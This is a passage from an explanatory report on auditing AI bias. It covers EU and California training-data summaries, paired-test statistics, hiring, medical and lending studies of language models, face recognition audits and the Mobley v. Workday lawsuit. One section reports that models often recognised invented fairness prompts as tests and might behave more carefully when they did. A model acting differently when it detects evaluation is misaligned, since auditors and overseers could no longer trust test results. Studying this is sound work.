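Anthropic's eighth graded summary, for Claude Haiku 5.5, received a slightly better transparency grade, a C+. Only 11 of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or higher for usefulness. Apart from Adobe's, these came from smaller companies and open projects, including Hugging Face and OpenLLM France. Since small teams can evidently fill in the form well, large companies can't easily argue that it takes too much work.

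Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models listed as missing a summary. IBM has four models on that list and none of the 80 summaries, although it ranked first in the Transparency Index. A company can apparently disclose a great deal about its models without publishing a summary.

Some of the 46 apparent gaps may not be real. Providers may use one summary for several models with identical training content, and the AI Accountability Lab has had trouble finding summaries that do exist. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary if Sol was built on Luna.

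### What the summaries leave out

The same post, from 7 August 2026, reported that most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes with each new collection, so a reader who wants to count the pages in Yoruba, for example, does not know which copy to search. The post also reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, even though the template asks for the largest ones. Without that list, nobody can check whether a model learned about a minority mainly from that minority's own newspapers or from forums hostile to it.

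The lab also objected to noncommittal wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Google published one document for a whole family of models, although the lab considered the differences in their training significant. If only one model in that family showed a disparity, a reader could not tell whether different data caused it.

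Readers can use section scores to find the weak parts of a summary. The AI Accountability Lab gave GPT-5.5 93% for transparency in the section on synthetic and other data, which is where human-labelled data belong. But that section does not have to mention annotators' backgrounds or instructions, so a high score does not mean that the developer disclosed them.

### Replies from developers and the AI Office

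When researchers searched in January 2026, they found four published summaries, none from a leading developer. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv at the time that they were working to understand the requirements. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. OpenAI has since said it publishes summaries in compliance with the Act, according to *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026).

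Blankvoort and colleagues asked the first four providers to discuss their grades. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote up their findings. It acknowledged the faults they had found and promised to take them into account. Its next summary, for Apertus 1.5, nevertheless received a B+ for transparency instead of an A.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the form, how they comply with copyright rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when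 Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it was listing summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

### A detailed summary and a sparse one

The table compares the summary for Apertus with a document that Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model. For each question about bias, it gives Blankvoort and colleagues' transparency score for the section that would answer it.

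| Question | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets did the developer use? | 100% | 4% |
| Which websites did it scrape? | 100% | 0% |
| Did it train on users' data? | 100% | 0% |
| Did other models or human annotators supply examples? | 100% | 9% |
| How did it handle opt-outs and illegal content? | 100% | 52% |
| Which languages, regions and groups do the data cover? | 75% | 71% |
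| Who labelled the data, and on what instructions? | Not asked | Not asked |
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Not asked | Not asked |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked the sections that did not apply, so readers can tell "none" from "no answer". The summary also identifies the public datasets, so readers can search them for a group's name or language. According to a presentation by Schlag (2026), removing the work of authors who opted out reduced Apertus's English data by 8% and the rest by 4%. The opt-out rule therefore affected English more, but these figures don't show whose writing was removed.

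Phi-4's document contains little information to search. Instead of stating whether it used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on user data is missing. However, Microsoft may not have intended the document as its legally required summary. Because Phi-4 came out before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to publish one.

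The two documents scored almost the same on general information, the section that covers languages and demographic details. That score is only a rough guide because it also includes routine items such as the model's name. But it suggests that Apertus's much better grades come mainly from its account of sources. That account is more useful to an investigator who is prepared to examine the datasets than to one who wants a direct answer about demographic groups.

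### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers had proposed documents better suited to finding bias years before either law. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, in which a dataset's creators state who collected the data, how the labels were made, whether the dataset identifies groups such as women or older people, and which uses they advise against. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, which reports a model's performance separately for different groups. A completed datasheet might have exposed the employer's treatment of foreign diplomas, but a model card might not have if the employer had tested the model against the same reviewers' labels.

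Some experimental evidence suggests that datasheets help. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and it tested whether engineers noticed problems, which is easier than correcting them. The result also doesn't apply to the legal summaries, which omit much of what a datasheet contains. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office test the template's fields with the people they are meant to serve.

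Because these documents are voluntary, developers can skip them or leave out the difficult parts. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of documentation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card. Large companies publish long reports of this kind, but often include little about data. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the model's training data. A reader learns from this that people wrote or rated some of the examples, and can ask OpenAI who they were.

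### Why a complete summary would still not be enough

Both laws have aims beyond copyright. The Commission's notice states that summaries may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and protect people from discrimination. Perkins Coie, a law firm, quotes a statement of AB 2013's purpose that includes letting people address a system's shortcomings. But the detailed questions mostly serve other interests. Four of California's twelve topics concern intellectual property, licensing or personal information. In Europe, the third part of the template deals with opt-outs and illegal content. Open Future, a policy group that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, welcomes the notice's recognition of anti-discrimination interests in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It complains, however, that the Commission made the template less detailed by accepting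 broad ranges instead of precise figures on size and composition.

Even precise figures would describe only what went into a model. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, the same share of wrong labels did very different damage in different datasets, but an exact summary of those errors would have looked much the same for each. A group's share of the examples is no more reliable as a guide to how accurate its decisions will be. Decisions may be accurate for a group that supplies only 2% of the examples if its cases resemble everyone else's, and wrong labels may lead to bad decisions even for a group that supplies half.

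## Measuring bias in a deployed system from outside

Someone who cannot see a system's training data can still measure bias in its decisions. One method is the *paired test*, in which an auditor submits cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and counts how often the decision changes. The other is to compare the decisions a system has already made about real people in different groups. Anyone who can submit cases can run a paired test. Records of real decisions are harder to get because they usually belong to the operator, but they show what happened to people who applied.

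### Designing the test

The auditor first chooses which decision to test, because the same model can look fair on one and biased on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions for men and women of six ethnic groups. The models estimated higher salaries for the men, but the jobs they recommended to men were only slightly more managerial, so an audit of the job recommendations alone would have found very little gender bias.

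Auditors must next choose how to indicate group membership. Most use names, and they need several for each group because any single name also suggests an age, a social class or a level of education. Even then, the result may hold only for names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared a language model's answers when a name, an explicit description or earlier conversation indicated a person's race. The answers shifted in almost the same way for Black and White people when the type of cue was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but the shifts for a single group were much less alike across different types of cue (about 0.66).

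The sign must also be one the system reacts to. In the foreign-diploma example, a paired test would reveal the problem if it swapped the diplomas, but not if it swapped only the names. An outsider who doesn't know what a system has learned must guess which proxy features to test.

The auditor also has to choose a measure, and a ratio can give a very different impression depending on which outcome it counts. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that American lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for conventional home-purchase loans in 2023, which made them 2.9 times as likely to deny a Black applicant. But 83.4% of Black applicants and 94.2% of White applicants were not denied, and the ratio of those rates is 0.89, which suggests a much smaller disparity. American employment regulators use the *four-fifths rule*,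 which treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign of *adverse impact* on the less-selected group. The lending figures would pass that test. Reporting both rates lets readers calculate either ratio.

### Telling a disparity from chance

Suppose a system selects 20% of the applicants in one group and 16% in another. The ratio is 0.8, exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule. Whether the gap could be luck depends on the number of cases. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test for two independent samples. It starts from the selection rate p in both groups together, here 18%, and computes the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

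standard error = √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

With 1,000 cases in each group, the standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 × 0.002) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points, so the gap of 4 points is about 2.3 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance produces one that large less than 5% of the time. With 200 cases in each group, the standard error rises to 3.8 points and the same gap is only about 1.0 standard error, which is quite compatible with equal treatment.

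Auditors should choose the sample size before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 20% and 16%, they need about 1,450 cases per group. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a résumé experiment on human employers, reports a calculated minimum of 10,612 applications and an actual sample of 36,880.

A paired test usually needs fewer cases, because the two versions differ only in the sign of group membership. Pairs that get the same decision add nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first group's version succeeds, and c the number in which only the second group's does. *McNemar's test* in effect divides b − c by √(b + c). If 1,000 pairs produce selection rates of 20% and 16%, with b = 50 and c = 10, the gap is 40/√60, or 5.2 standard errors.

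| Gap of 4 points, in standard errors | 1,000 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Matched pairs, 6% of which get different decisions | 5.2 | 2.3 |

Language models may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test of six models on a clinical task, in which the models chose a different action in 2.5% to 23.7% of repetitions of an unchanged prompt. An auditor who changes the patient's sex and reports only how many decisions flipped may be reporting this noise. Random flips go in both directions and tend to cancel in b − c, so the net gap is better evidence of bias than the number of flips.

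Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, and about 69 of them would look significant by luck alone at the 5% level. They therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many.

### Language models in hiring

Some well-known early tests found that language models preferred white and male candidates. Researchers at the University of Washington reported that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred candidates with white-associated names in 50% to 95% of 40 occupations, depending on the model and setting. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead but not by how much, so a model that always ranked white-associated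 names slightly higher would score 100%.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured hiring bias in 14 models. They took about 6,000 real American job advertisements and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. Each model was asked for a yes-or-no decision on giving each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It also favoured men by 1.9 points. Its racial gap was about the same as in a large field experiment on human employers, where Black names reduced the rate of contact by 2.1 points.

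Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap in either direction. Of the 12 also tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either test.

Other recent experiments also found a preference for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models rated Japanese résumés with female names 0.16 points higher on average than the same résumés with male names. Across 2,976 pairs, the effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and one model showed no significant preference. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that women were 14% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, averaged over its models. The 14% is a relative increase, so it cannot be compared directly with gaps in percentage points.

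Keita and colleagues found the opposite for pay. All five of their models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from the researchers' wording, which described men with adjectives such as "decisive" and women with ones such as "empathetic", as people writing recommendations often do. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same description and retested four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert.

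The newest models in these studies showed the least bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied only the name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. To test how small a bias they could detect, they added artificial biases to the triage rankings. They reliably detected the large biases but not the smallest, so their result is good evidence against large disparities in that setting and weaker evidence against small ones.

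### Why the hiring studies disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers do after pretraining first reversed the old preference and then moved models towards neutrality. The models' order of release fits this account, but the study did not establish the cause because it included only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after that training. A model's age cannot fully explain its bias. GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' test, but in Keita and colleagues' study it estimated higher earnings for men of every group, including White and Black men, than for the matching women.

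Results may depend on the task. A model that estimates salaries may reproduce the pay gap described in its training data, even if it would choose a woman over a man for an interview. The form of the question also affects the size of the measured bias. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), six open models chose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87%. When nothing else distinguishes two candidates, a slight preference can decide almost every choice. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, their models declared one every time the applications differed only in the names.

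Realistic detail can bring out bias that a simple prompt does not. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models showed little bias when given simple hiring prompts with instructions against it. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and only 12 invented profiles in each field, so the models they tested might behave differently in an employer's software.

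The wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. The order of candidates can also affect the results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as much as any effect of race they measured there. An auditor who always lists the white candidate first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

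*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten tests on ten leading models. The tests detected bias but generally differed on which models had the most, so switching to whichever model did best on a published test is risky. An employer needs to test its own model with its own instructions and advertisements, because these studies cannot show which way its system is biased.

### Comparing real hiring decisions

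Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company whose software recommended job applicants based on how they played online games. Across all jobs, it recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The researchers also examined each job separately, in line with American guidelines. Of the 772 positions with enough applicants to assess adverse impact against Black candidates, 10.6% showed it after correction for the number of tests. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates.

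Pooling data from several employers can hide bias, because a disparity at one employer can cancel an opposite disparity at another. If an algorithm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women could still be equal. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its guidance lets a vendor supply data pooled from several employers.

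Real records also have gaps. About 60% of pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers did not test whether the games predicted performance at work. The disparities are grounds for investigating those positions, but they do not show how many equally capable people the software rejected.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 entries from Barcelona's public employment agency, each matching a candidate to a vacancy. Men and women did equally well overall, but at middle salaries women reached the shortlist at 0.79 times the men's rate. Women aged 46 to 55 also fell below the four-fifths line, at 0.77. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this absence by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Selection rates cannot reveal it because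 they count only people who entered the process.

### Medical advice

In the largest medical test, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the experiment, which produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others with the same symptoms. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, and urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black or homeless.

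These differences may not all harm the same people. An unnecessary procedure is harmful, but more urgent attention could help a patient whose condition a doctor might underestimate. The researchers found no clinical reason for the differences, which shows unequal treatment but not who ended up worse off.

American doctors are well documented to give racial minorities less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested for this. In their larger study, they ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians and six of their own, varying the patient's race and sex. No difference remained statistically significant after correction. The differences in estimated pain were all within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and nearly all of those on the clinicians' cases were within a quarter of a point.

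Their results on opioid prescriptions are much weaker evidence of equal treatment. That study was smaller, covering four models, and although it found no disparity, it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups.

The two sets of results are compatible. Omar and colleagues found their largest effects in mental health referrals rather than pain, and for groups defined by sexuality and gender identity, which Young and Matthews did not test. Results also differ between models and settings. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen's output suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews included Qwen models in their panel and found no such difference. A hospital that wants to know how its system treats women in pain therefore has to test that task on that system.

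### Lending

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models treat a mortgage application differently because of the home's neighbourhood. They took real applications for homes in areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a second version of each. The second version kept the applicant's finances the same but placed the home in a mostly White area with a similar relative income in the same city. They tested four small open models on 8,373 such pairs.

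Three of the four models denied the minority-area version of the application significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, denying 54.7% of applications when the home was in a Hispanic area of New York and 34.0% when it was in a White one. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood or obey fair-lending law did not reliably reduce the disparity and sometimes increased it.

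The test gave the models the percentage of minority residents in each area as a plain number. A lender could leave that number out, although an address might reveal much the same thing. Real lenders had also denied all of these applications, so the gaps may be smaller among applicants with stronger finances. The models' small size is another limitation. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference in lending decisions by much more capable models, but they changed only the applicant's name. It is therefore unclear from these two studies whether the better models or the weaker sign of race explains the different results.

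Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons for denial. When a model denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-area one. This happened even with Mistral, whose decisions were nearly equal for the two versions. The differences were small. In the New York example, Llama gave an average of 2.46 reasons for the minority-area version and 2.27 for the other. But an applicant who receives an extra reason has one more thing to fix before applying again, and an audit that counted only approvals would miss this difference.

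### Face recognition

Paired tests do not suit face recognition well, because nobody can change the race of a person in a photograph and leave everything else the same. Testers can instead use photographs of people whose identity they know and count the true and false matches in each group, without relying on labels that may be wrong.

The best-known early audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, reported on algorithms that recognise who someone is. In many of them, the rate of false matches varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3. NIST expected smaller differences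 from the most accurate algorithms because they made far fewer errors.

Systems that police used years later still had large gaps. British forces search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the search algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* identifies the algorithm as a Cognitec product. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives false positive rates at a lower setting of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At that setting, a false match was roughly 100 times as likely for an Asian person as for a white person, and about 140 times as likely for a Black person.

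The key setting is the threshold for reporting a match. Raising it reduces false matches but produces fewer leads. MCTD, a Cambridge research centre, describes an earlier test of a different system, the live cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police. At a threshold of 0.6 or higher, false matches were rare and did not differ significantly by race, age or gender. A face recognition test result is therefore incomplete without the threshold that police actually use.

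Operators may prefer a setting they know is biased. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had known about the bias in the database search for more than a year. They persuaded officials to reverse a corrective measure after complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only shortly before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called this disappointing given the ICO's regular contact with the police and the government.

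The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant" bias. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many searches the test included, because a gap that is significant in a sample of 1,000 can fail to be significant in a sample of 200 (see the earlier arithmetic).

Regulators have also compared the errors a system makes in use. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Federal regulators noted more false matches in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

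### From a simulated choice to a real decision

Most of the language-model tests above used invented requests, which a model may recognise as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed their models an earlier request and asked what it had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when the four applications had differed only in the names, but only 2% of the time when the applications had also differed in quality. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual, although the researchers could not determine whether recognition changed any decisions. Varying the quality of the applications makes the test look more like ordinary work.

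An outsider may also be testing the wrong configuration. Young and Matthews found that models prescribed the higher opioid dose to the same White male patient in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's system may use its own instructions, a compressed version of the model or a different reasoning mode, so a test of the public chatbot may not show how the hospital's system behaves, even if both run on the same underlying model.

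Human reviewers can change the result again. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. This is strong evidence that a reviewer may pass a bias on, but the participants had only four minutes for each task and nobody's job depended on the outcome.

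Professional recruiters in Denmark did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 vacancies at the job portal Jobindex. Recruiters there could use a list of AI recommendations or skip it. The study divided the rate at which women in the CV database appeared on each list by the rate for men.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
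| AI, highest-ranked recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI list and then searched further | 0.85 |

The recruiters contacted a more equal mix than the AI recommended, and the combination came closest to equality. A paired test of the recommendation model alone would therefore have exaggerated the disparity in who received a message. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how hard a vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of jobs involved rather than any benefit from seeing the recommendations.

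Randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI system would show how it affects their decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people who decide alone with people who see an AI prediction, and with people who also see the evidence behind it. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others, since a reviewer who overrules the AI only for men could create a disparity that the model does not have.

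### Finding the part responsible

A paired test shows that the changed detail affected the decision, but not why. If a chatbot rates a résumé lower under a Black name, the cause could be the text it first learned from, the ratings later used to tune it, or the operator's system prompt. An outsider who can run the same model without that prompt can test the last possibility, but telling the first two apart usually requires access to the developer's data or earlier versions of the model.

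Real decisions are even harder to interpret because several people and programs have often acted on each case. In Barcelona, an employer described a vacancy, an analyst turned the description into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returned candidates, and the analyst chose a shortlist. Nobody recorded why the analysts chose their search terms or which candidates the platform left out. The agency did not know how the platform ranked people, and the auditors could not find out. Galdón-Clavell could measure how often women reached the shortlist at each salary level, but could not tell whether the platform had left women out or the analysts had passed them over.

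## Getting at training data that has not been published

An investigator who has measured a disparity but has never seen the training data has three options. A court or regulator may be able to make the company hand over data. The model's output may reveal which texts it learned from. Researchers can also study how data affect the few models whose developers publish all their training data, then examine whether closed models behave the same way. Only the legal route is likely to produce records of real applicants and their labels, but it is slow. After almost four years, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, the main American lawsuit over hiring software, have obtained only part of what they asked for.

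### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected for every one, sometimes within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

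Mobley's complaint alleges that the algorithms behind one Workday tool learn only from a company's current employees, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If so, current employment serves as the label for a good applicant, and a model trained at a company with few workers over 40 might give older applicants low scores regardless of ability. The complaint connects this tool to pymetrics, the company whose recommendations Bommasani and colleagues analysed. Workday told the court that the tool only links employers to other companies' AI features, but it introduced no evidence for this. It also disputes the broader claim that it trains its AI on employers' workforces.

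The plaintiffs also point to proxy features. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes a similar claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities because of gaps in their employment history. Workday answers that its technology considers only job qualifications, but an employer may well regard a degree or an unbroken career as a qualification.

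Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the case continue on a theory of *disparate impact*, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity. The first step requires records of many applicants, and the other two probably require some knowledge of how the software works.

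### Whether a vendor can be liable

Workday argued that employment law did not apply to it because it does not employ the people its customers hire. Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. After Mobley amended it, she ruled in July that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, as the law firm Proskauer reports. On Mobley's account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", but was recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin's reasoning suggests that a vendor whose product only applied each employer's hand-written rules would have had a better defence.

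In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. The test at that stage is roughly whether the allegations are plausible, and the ruling only allowed other applicants to be notified and join the case. In June 2026 she added that California's discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

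### What the plaintiffs obtained

American courts let each side demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. The table lists the plaintiffs' main requests.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Customers that use the AI features | Workday provided a list |
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Refused as legally privileged |
| Records of applicants to Workday's customers | Refused because Workday does not control them |
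| Workday's own workforce filings to federal agencies | Ordered |

The local news site DanvilleSanRamon reports that Workday opposed listing the customers of HiredScore, a product it deployed after Mobley sued. In July 2025, Lin ordered Workday to list them. The plaintiffs caused some of the delay in getting at the data themselves. They had a customer list by 7 October, but Lin noted in her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had sent no subpoenas to third parties by mid-January, although they had repeatedly called third-party evidence central. She wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

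Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the other requests in late May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she refused to order Workday to hand over its bias tests because its lawyers had chosen the data, the company had used the results to get legal advice, and it had not given them to any regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, adds that the legal protection for the tests covers the lawyers' selection and analysis but not the raw data. Lin upheld the decision in June.

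This gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check this. They argued that the company had given up its privilege by advertising the tests in a fact sheet. Beeler disagreed because Workday had not relied on the results in court. Houston Harbaugh warns that if Workday ever does rely on them, it may have to produce the underlying data. Routine tests that a company runs for business or regulatory reasons are also less likely to be privileged.

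Workday's contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler found that this did not give Workday a right to obtain the data whenever it wanted. After being refused the applicant records, the plaintiffs had to ask the employers for them, and some employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

Workday did have to produce its own filings, because it uses the same AI tools to hire its staff. One of them, the EEO-1 report, lists the number of employees by job category, race and sex. The report cannot show which applicants the software ranked low, and it does not record age.

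### The case in late 2026

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to represent everyone affected as a class. On 10 November, Workday filed its opposition and a motion to break up the age group, which by then had more than 15,000 members. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records they had obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

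The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, whether or not the software discriminates, because nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40 without knowing who is over 40. The argument that the features were trained on different data could also hurt their case, since a fault in the labels used to train one feature may not exist in the labels used for another.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Because most applications fail everywhere, rejected applicants would describe much the same experience with or without a biased tool. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly eight for every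 100 applications. A better test would be whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that switched the features on, which again requires applicant records with ages.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and none of the rulings above required the company to produce its models' training data.

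### What European regulators can demand

Regulators can obtain documents without winning a lawsuit. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to cover where the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered them, and what methods it used to detect "identifiable biases". Developers have to disclose much less in the public summary. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand further information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can fine a company that fails to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

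These powers, in force since August 2026, help outsiders only indirectly, because officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A researcher may learn that the Commission has acted against a developer without learning what was in the data.

Article 74 goes further for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes most software for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. It gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as they need it for their work. Mobley's lawyers lack similar access. But the 2026 Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its developer later changes its design significantly. A hiring tool that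 has been in use for years could therefore remain exempt.

### The retreat of US federal enforcement

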